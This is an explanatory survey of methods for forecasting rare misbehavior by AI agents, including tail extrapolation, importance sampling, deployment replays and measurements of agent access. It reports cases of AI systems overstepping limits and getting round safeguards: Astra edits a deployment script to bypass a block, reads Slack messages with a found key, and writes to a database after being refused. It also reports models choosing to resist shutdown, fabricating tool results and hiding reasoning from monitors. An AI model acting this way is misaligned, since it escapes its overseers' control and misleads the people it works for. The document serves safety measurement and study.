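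The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the result for 90,000 prompts from 900. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. This overstates the practical error, because many of the probabilities were so small that a large relative error made no practical difference. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

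Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) traced the straight-line method's tendency to overestimate partly to how it plots the test scores. It treats the highest scores as a little more common than they usually are, which makes the extrapolated scores too high. They warn that this overestimation is not a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the test and the shape of the tail.

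The results on misaligned actions are more relevant to agents. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job in a field such as sales or medicine. They combined these with 107 multiple-choice questions on power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model moving its own weights or important information elsewhere). In one question, the model had to choose between resisting and accepting a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned answer.

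On average, the forecast of the highest probability for a question was off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve, and 24% of the forecasts were too low. The average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve, when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions.

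These forecasts cover answers, not actions in a run with tools. The mailbox experiments by Jaipersaud and Creager showed that a model may do much less harm when it has to find the conflict by itself. The forecasts also start from a threat the researchers supplied. Every model that answered the shutdown question faced a shutdown, and only its job description varied. The results show how the answer changes across 100,000 job descriptions, but not how often an assistant in sales or medicine learns that somebody is about to switch it off.

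### Inputs that the test does not contain

The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. They hope past use will often represent future use, but note that attackers adapt and people use models in new ways. Their forecasts therefore account for the scale of a deployment, but the exposure rate remains unknown.

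Drawing test inputs from real use would make the sample reflect the exposure rate, but a small sample may still miss the runs that matter. Suppose one real run in 10,000 contains a conflict, a threat and an opportunity, and a model misbehaves in half of those runs and almost never in others. A sample of 1,000 real runs has a 90% chance of containing no run with all three. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from harmless work, and extrapolating from them with a fitted line could give a forecast of almost no risk, even though the model would misbehave about 500 times in 10 million runs.

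Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast is too low when the test is missing a rare kind of input. They also set up this problem in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was also too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so drawing both from the same source does not guarantee an accurate forecast. An accurate forecast also requires the scores to stay close to a straight line far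 beyond the test, and for many distributions they do not.

To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model itself so that a line through the scores of a small test set would predict the highest scores in a large one. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But the training needs many inputs like those in deployment, and a developer who lacks examples of exposed runs can't use it to improve forecasts for those runs. A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its response, so they recommend additional checks that the training never used.

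### Sampling the same prompt thousands of times

A forecast from elicitation probabilities depends on accurate estimates of them, and the direct way to estimate them is to sample the same prompt repeatedly. In the study of repeated prompts described earlier, Broadwater compared 3 responses per prompt with 100. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts with the larger sample. The estimated rates became fairly stable after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, but they were all 1% or more. A prompt with no failures in 100 responses could still have an elicitation probability of 3%.

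In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
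| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally safe in the first column, but with repeated sampling Llama gave a harmful response to nearly three times as many requests. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Even if a request produces no failures in 10,000 responses, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.03%. Taking 10,000 samples from an agent would require 10,000 complete runs from the same starting point.

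### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare event happens. It makes the event common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra members of a small minority to get enough answers to analyze, then give each of those answers less weight in the national total.

For a language model, the researcher samples from a second model, called the proposal, which misbehaves more often than the original. Each response x gets a correction weight equal to the probability of that response under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

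w(x) = P(x | original) / P(x | proposal)

The estimate of the original model's failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. Suppose the proposal gives a harmful response in 250 of 500 samples, and these responses have an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure.

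Angell and colleagues made their proposals with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards a behavior. They found the pattern by comparing the model's average activity on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the steered and original models or let the original take over after the first few words. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to get matching estimates. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions.

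Estimates that need less computation made it practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A precise elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide even to other prompts that ask for the same thing.

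They also used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities a forecast needs. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well. But both groups came from the same pool of rewordings, so this again tests a change of scale, not a change in the kind of input.

### Failures that the proposal misses

The proposal has to fail in all the important ways the original model can. If it rarely fails in one of these ways, the correction weights for those failures become huge and make the estimate unstable, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

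Suppose a model commits blackmail in 1 of 100,000 responses to some input and secretly sabotages a colleague's work in 9 of 100,000. The researcher samples from a proposal distribution in which half the responses contain blackmail but only 1 in 10 million contains sabotage. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain about 500 cases of blackmail and no sabotage. The estimate will then be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true failure rate, and it will look precise because it is based on so many failures. In the rare sample with one case of sabotage, that case has a weight of 900 and raises the estimate to about 90%. The estimates average out to the true rate over infinitely many samples, but a developer who has only one sample can get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

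Long responses make the problem worse. A response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (word fragments). If the original model finds each token just 1% more likely than the proposal does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Agent runs can be much longer. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models without extended reasoning. They suggest extending the method to conversations with a simulated user, but the result would then depend on how realistic that user is. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

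Yang and colleagues train the proposal by adjusting the original model's weights, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. They used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the text. The results show that researchers can estimate very small probabilities accurately, but they do not yet show this for a harmful plan that unfolds over a long run.

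Another method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), needs no separate proposal model. It cuts off a finished text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors unusual texts, repeats this many times, and then corrects for that bias as in importance sampling. They used it to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. The method also yields a collection of rare texts, which could help developers find out how a failure comes about. However, Yang and colleagues found that it can get stuck on texts similar to those it already has. In their comparison, it never found the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

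Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have the original model write many responses at once. They pause it at intervals to copy the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event, divide each one's weight among its copies, and drop some of the others. The total weight stays the same, so misjudging which responses are promising makes the estimate less precise but still right on average. Researchers can also reuse the same samples after changing the definition of a failure, which would help where the line between misbehavior and clumsy work is unclear.

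### Searching for rare inputs

These sampling methods keep the input fixed, but an agent's risk of failure depends on which inputs it gets. In 2024 ARC, an AI alignment research group, applied importance sampling to the inputs. It sampled inputs that made a chosen output more likely and weighted them by how common they were in the original distribution. On very small models and single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, this worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity.

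The method fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to trace back to its input. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, although the probability of that code is easy to calculate. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase would pose a similar problem.

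In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare inputs without access to the model's internals. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, search similar prompts for even more extreme responses, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the top 10%, for example, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. They use this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long responses.

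The random prompts come from a formula that uses the vocabulary of another language model, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different one. They warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. Replaying real conversations gives more natural inputs, but they note that it loses precision when the behavior is very rare.

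## Forecasts made by replaying real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can take test inputs from the millions its users have written, instead of making them up. In a deployment simulation, researchers take the openings of past conversations, have a new model write the next response to each, and count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and checked the forecasts against the models' later behavior in ChatGPT.

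### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, keep each conversation through that message, and delete the rest. X writes the next response in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet. For each kind they track, the researchers give a grader model fixed instructions, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast. After X's release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the rates.

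This procedure needs no separate estimate of exposure. Let eₖ(Y) be the share of Y's responses that fall in situation k, and rₖ(X) the rate at which X misbehaves in that situation. Then

forecast = Σₖ eₖ(Y) × rₖ(X)

actual rate = Σₖ eₖ(X) × rₖ(X)

Because the researchers choose the openings at random, each situation appears about as often as it did in real use, even if nobody thought to list it. If one user message in 5,000 contains a threat to switch to a rival product, about one replayed opening in 5,000 will too. The forecast is accurate if users bring X the same mix of situations as they brought Y, and if X behaves in the replay as it would in the product.

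The forecast gives only the product of exposure and the conditional misbehavior rate. A low figure could mean that X handles pressure well or that it rarely faces any. Separating the two would require someone to label the openings that contain a conflict, a threat and an opportunity. Without those labels, a company whose agents do different work can't adjust the forecast to its own mix of situations.

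The unit also differs from the one in the expected-harm formula. Williams and colleagues count misbehaviors per 100,000 responses, and a run or conversation may contain many responses. At 35 misbehaviors per 100,000 responses, 100,000 conversations of ten responses each would contain 350 misbehaviors.

### Twenty kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

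The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

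The simulation usually predicted the direction of larger changes correctly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of its prompts, so it could not predict a change. With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

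In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three models. Some misbehaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast that only ranked misbehaviors correctly by how common they are would also correlate strongly. The median error, a factor of 1.5, is more informative. The worst errors were about ten times as large.

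The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
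| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, correctly predicting that the rate would more than triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its large gain on tool results almost cancelled out its large loss on fabricated facts, and its next-largest loss was on calculator hacking. An earlier version of the analysis slightly favored the simulation because a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated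 facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when changes were large enough to matter. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. A large predicted change is a reason to investigate, though the predicted fall in calculator hacking was in the wrong direction.

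The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also fairly weak. The simulation's forecasts were closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before the release, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

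A replay can also reveal misbehavior that nobody expected. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit flagged it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. If their assumptions hold, this rules out any new kind of misalignment more common than about one response in 35,000. One assumption is that the audit catches every behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Its single success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence for this because that behavior was fairly common.

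### Errors from the setting and errors from the inputs

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The inputs then came from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so any difference from its actual rate had to come from the simulated setting. They also compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the setting were the same in both, so that difference had to come from the inputs. In symbols,

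forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own openings) × (replay on own openings / actual)

The first factor on the right is the error from the inputs, and the second is the error from the setting. These errors can cancel out. If old inputs halve the rate and an unrealistic setting doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

The largest errors came mostly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the setting must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

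The change in what users asked from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did not matter much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use past exposure to predict future exposure. But while a single model was in use, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused all of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, and they warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

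Forecasts are hard to check because the forecasting method keeps changing. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed openings contain few of the clues that reveal a traditional test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues collected runs by GPT-5.2 from real use, replays and traditional tests, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 which runs were tests. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each traditional test as tests. They labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replays.

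The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about how somebody would grade or monitor the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment test runs. On all three measures, replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

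A forecast from replays therefore avoids most of the distortion that evaluation awareness may cause in a blackmail test. But even if models rarely suspect a test on average, they could do so more often in the runs that matter most. According to a reply in the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated runs. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehavior. Suspicion and misbehavior may therefore occur in the same small group of runs, where the simulation has to be especially realistic.

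### Replaying coding agents

Chat conversations are easy to replay because the next response depends mostly on the text so far. An agent's next step also depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would be risky because it might leak data or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, so it could return the same result whenever the new agent made the same request. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

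They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn. The researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of each run and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra material and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of it. The researchers had refined the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and they used only runs for which they had the complete code.

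When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones. Comparing these rates is a better check than the judge's choices, because a simulation can look realistic and still change how often a model misbehaves.

Other companies simulate tools more simply, for a more modest purpose. Developers at the digital bank Nubank screen customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated runs. Each batch takes less than ten minutes and uses made-up results for tools that depend on stored data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this as support for development decisions, not a perfect copy of real use. The screen caught broken tool calls, which affect many runs. It would be almost useless for detecting a rare misbehavior, since 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

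OpenAI has since used agent replays for new releases. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used them to predict that the model would take severe unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. When employees started using the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. This is one of the few times anyone has checked a forecast of agent misbehavior against real use. The check was not fully independent, because some of the replayed openings came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

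OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged a severe action in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The examples in the card show what this kind of misbehavior looks like in ordinary work:

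- A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.
- A user wanted an urgent change deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again.
- A user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. After the normal route refused access, Astra tried to write them directly into the database.

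In the last two runs, a goal conflict and an opportunity arose without anyone arranging them. None of the published descriptions mentions a threat to the agent. This fits the AM-Bench results, in which an opportunity alone was often enough for milder misconduct.

The same model misbehaved much more often in a test designed to elicit misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Dividing 0.063% by 12% would not give an exposure rate, because the tasks and the actions counted as misbehavior were different.

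One reason to treat the 0.063% with caution is that Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so awareness expressed in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement. The next model may be harder to test this way, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's November system card (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

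The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehavior, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore reflect missed cases. This is less of a worry for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognize without the reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

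ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting misbehavior rates with those from real use.

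The forecasts were rough but informative. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat conversations and 1.75 when they used recent private ones. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

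The graders normally read the model's written reasoning, which outsiders often can't see. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, removing that reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat was a much weaker substitute when it came to agents. For the six categories most closely tied to agent work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so replaying them will rarely turn up an agent with a deadline and access to a payment system.

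Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a judge found any misalignment. Eleven of these models also had a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. In that case, the agreement would be poor evidence about how any of the models behave under pressure.

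### Agents under pressure

The main study's conversations are poorly suited to estimating harm from pressured agents. The study left out Codex, business accounts and the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. An agent that handles a company's email or pays its invoices would normally run on one of these. The study also left out conversations with attached files and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Its categories of misbehavior don't include sabotage, blackmail or leaking a company's documents, and the most common ones, such as fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, usually do little damage per case. The later Codex replays are more relevant, but they cover the work of OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI warns against applying the results directly to outside customers.

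Replays are also limited by having the new model take over for only one turn. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This limit could matter more for agents under pressure, because the old model's behavior helped determine the opening. If a manager pushes an agent to skip an approval and the old model gives in at the first request, the manager has no reason to send the angrier messages that would have followed a refusal. Replaying that conversation therefore can't show how a new model would respond to them.

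A more capable agent may also look in places its predecessor never opened. If the old agent did not read a certain mailbox, the original run has no record of its messages, so the tool simulator has to retrieve them through a read-only connection or invent them. Invented messages contain threats and opportunities only as often as the simulator writes them. A replay therefore presents these at their natural rate in what the old agent saw, but may not in what the new agent finds on its own. Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox experiments suggest that this could matter a great deal, since their model's rate of harm rose about ninefold when it no longer had to search for the relevant messages.

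Rare failures are difficult to measure even with a perfect simulation. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that produces 10 million responses a year could have almost 50 cases of a behavior just below that limit. In the invented example with 10 million runs and 5 misbehaviors a year, a developer would have to replay about 6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Neither model's Codex replays produced an action that the monitor judged to be part of a broader misaligned plan, but with 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000.

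Extrapolating from near misses could extend the forecasts to rarer events. Williams and colleagues also propose stratified sampling, which means replaying more of the risky openings and then correcting for the oversampling. Neither method would help if the danger came from a tool the old model did not have, because conversations from before the tool was introduced may never lead the new model to use it.

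## What observation of deployed agents shows

No published study has counted how often goal conflict, threat and opportunity occur together in real agent runs. Developers and researchers have published partial measures, mostly of what agents can access and how closely people supervise them. Several organizations also collect incidents, but they don't know how many runs had no incident.

### Access and approval

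The most detailed measurements are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' API traffic and had Claude classify them. A tool call is a single step, such as opening a file or sending a message. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. It judged only 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

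The figure for human involvement is probably too high. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because a customer can review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Supervision was weaker on harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones. If the same percentages applied to whole runs, nine runs in ten were simple, and goal conflicts arose only in the remaining, highly complex runs, then 15% of all runs would be unsupervised, compared with 33% of runs with a conflict. A developer who applied the 15% average to conflicts would underestimate the number that go unsupervised by more than half.

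Some of the riskiest calls in the sample were probably tests. The group with the highest average risk score was code that secretly passed on access keys, and Anthropic believes that many calls of this kind came from safety evaluations. Such tests could far outnumber real cases in a count of rare situations. If one call in 100,000 came from a real agent under pressure and one in 1,000 came from a test imitating that situation, 99% of the apparent cases would be tests. Anthropic also left out groups of similar calls that came from too few customers, so an unusual situation at one company would not appear in its list.

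The larger obstacle is that Anthropic's percentages describe steps rather than runs, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. If every run had 50 tool calls, a 0.8% share of irreversible actions could mean that 40% of runs contain one such action each, or that 0.8% of runs consist entirely of them. The sample also gives more weight to long runs, because they contain more calls.

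Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let it work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That probably works well for a long series of code edits, which a user can undo, but less well for a payment.

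Most agent turns are short and leave little time for something to go wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as long as the median, and the agent may read far more during it. A survey of typical turns could therefore miss much of agents' exposure to risk.

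In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein separated tools that only read or analyze information from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of this rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were also spreading quickly.

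An agent that can only read cannot forge an approval, so this trend suggests that opportunities for such misbehavior have become more common, though it doesn't show how common they are. Stein measured use by downloads, and download counts were available for about a fifth of the software packages that contain the tools. A developer may download the same tool again for a new machine, and a single download may serve thousands of runs. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Action tools' share of downloads would also rise if more agents had built-in search and reading tools, since nobody would need to download those.

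Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how long they ran unsupervised, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened. This is a share of deployers, and the less cautious ones may account for most of the runs. If each of the other 32% started ten times as many runs as each of the 68%, 82% of all runs would have no such limit.

### Goal conflict and threat

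There is less evidence on goal conflict. The closest published figures are from Anthropic and cover why Claude Code stops on its own, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Of those stops, 13% were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval.

An agent without the right credentials can ask for them or look for another way in, as GPT-6 Astra did when it read Slack messages with a key it had found. Anthropic's 12% covers only agents that stopped to ask, so it leaves out any that found another key and carried on. The share of runs with a blocked goal could be much higher or lower than 12%.

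Impossible tasks are another likely source of conflict, as Bouke's comparison of solved and unsolved tasks suggested. They would be hard to count in ordinary use, because even the people who set a task may not know it is impossible. METR notes that the developers of one security benchmark included unsolvable tasks by accident, since it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. Similarly, an office manager might ask an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts without knowing that one has a page missing.

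None of these studies records how often an agent learns that somebody may replace it, shut it down or take away its access. This information would usually be in the messages an agent reads, so a list of its tools and permissions would not reveal it. Two surveys of the same runs could also report very different exposure rates just because they define a threat differently. Inevitable failure at the task counts as a threat too, so a survey that included every blocked task would find far more threats than one that included only plans to replace the agent.

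### Growth in the number of runs

Expected harm also depends on the number of runs, which no public source counts across companies. Chip sales give a rough idea of how fast that number could be growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the amount of agent work all AI chips sold to date could handle grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The year ended in the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% range for the 4.6-fold estimate is 4.2 to 5.1, according to a Russian news summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

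If the number of runs grew as fast as capacity and nothing else changed, a developer who expected 5 misbehaviors last year should expect 23 this year. But runs may grow more slowly than capacity, because chips can stand idle or do other work and agents have been taking on longer tasks. If the average run needed twice as much computing, the same growth in capacity would support only 2.3 times as many runs, although each run would give the agent more chances to meet a conflict.

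The estimate also relies on a calculation of how fast each chip can do agent work. When Epoch checked this calculation against a real AI model, one of Nvidia's newest chips reached only about half its calculated speed. If older chips come closer to their calculated speeds, the true growth was less than 4.6-fold. Epoch expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

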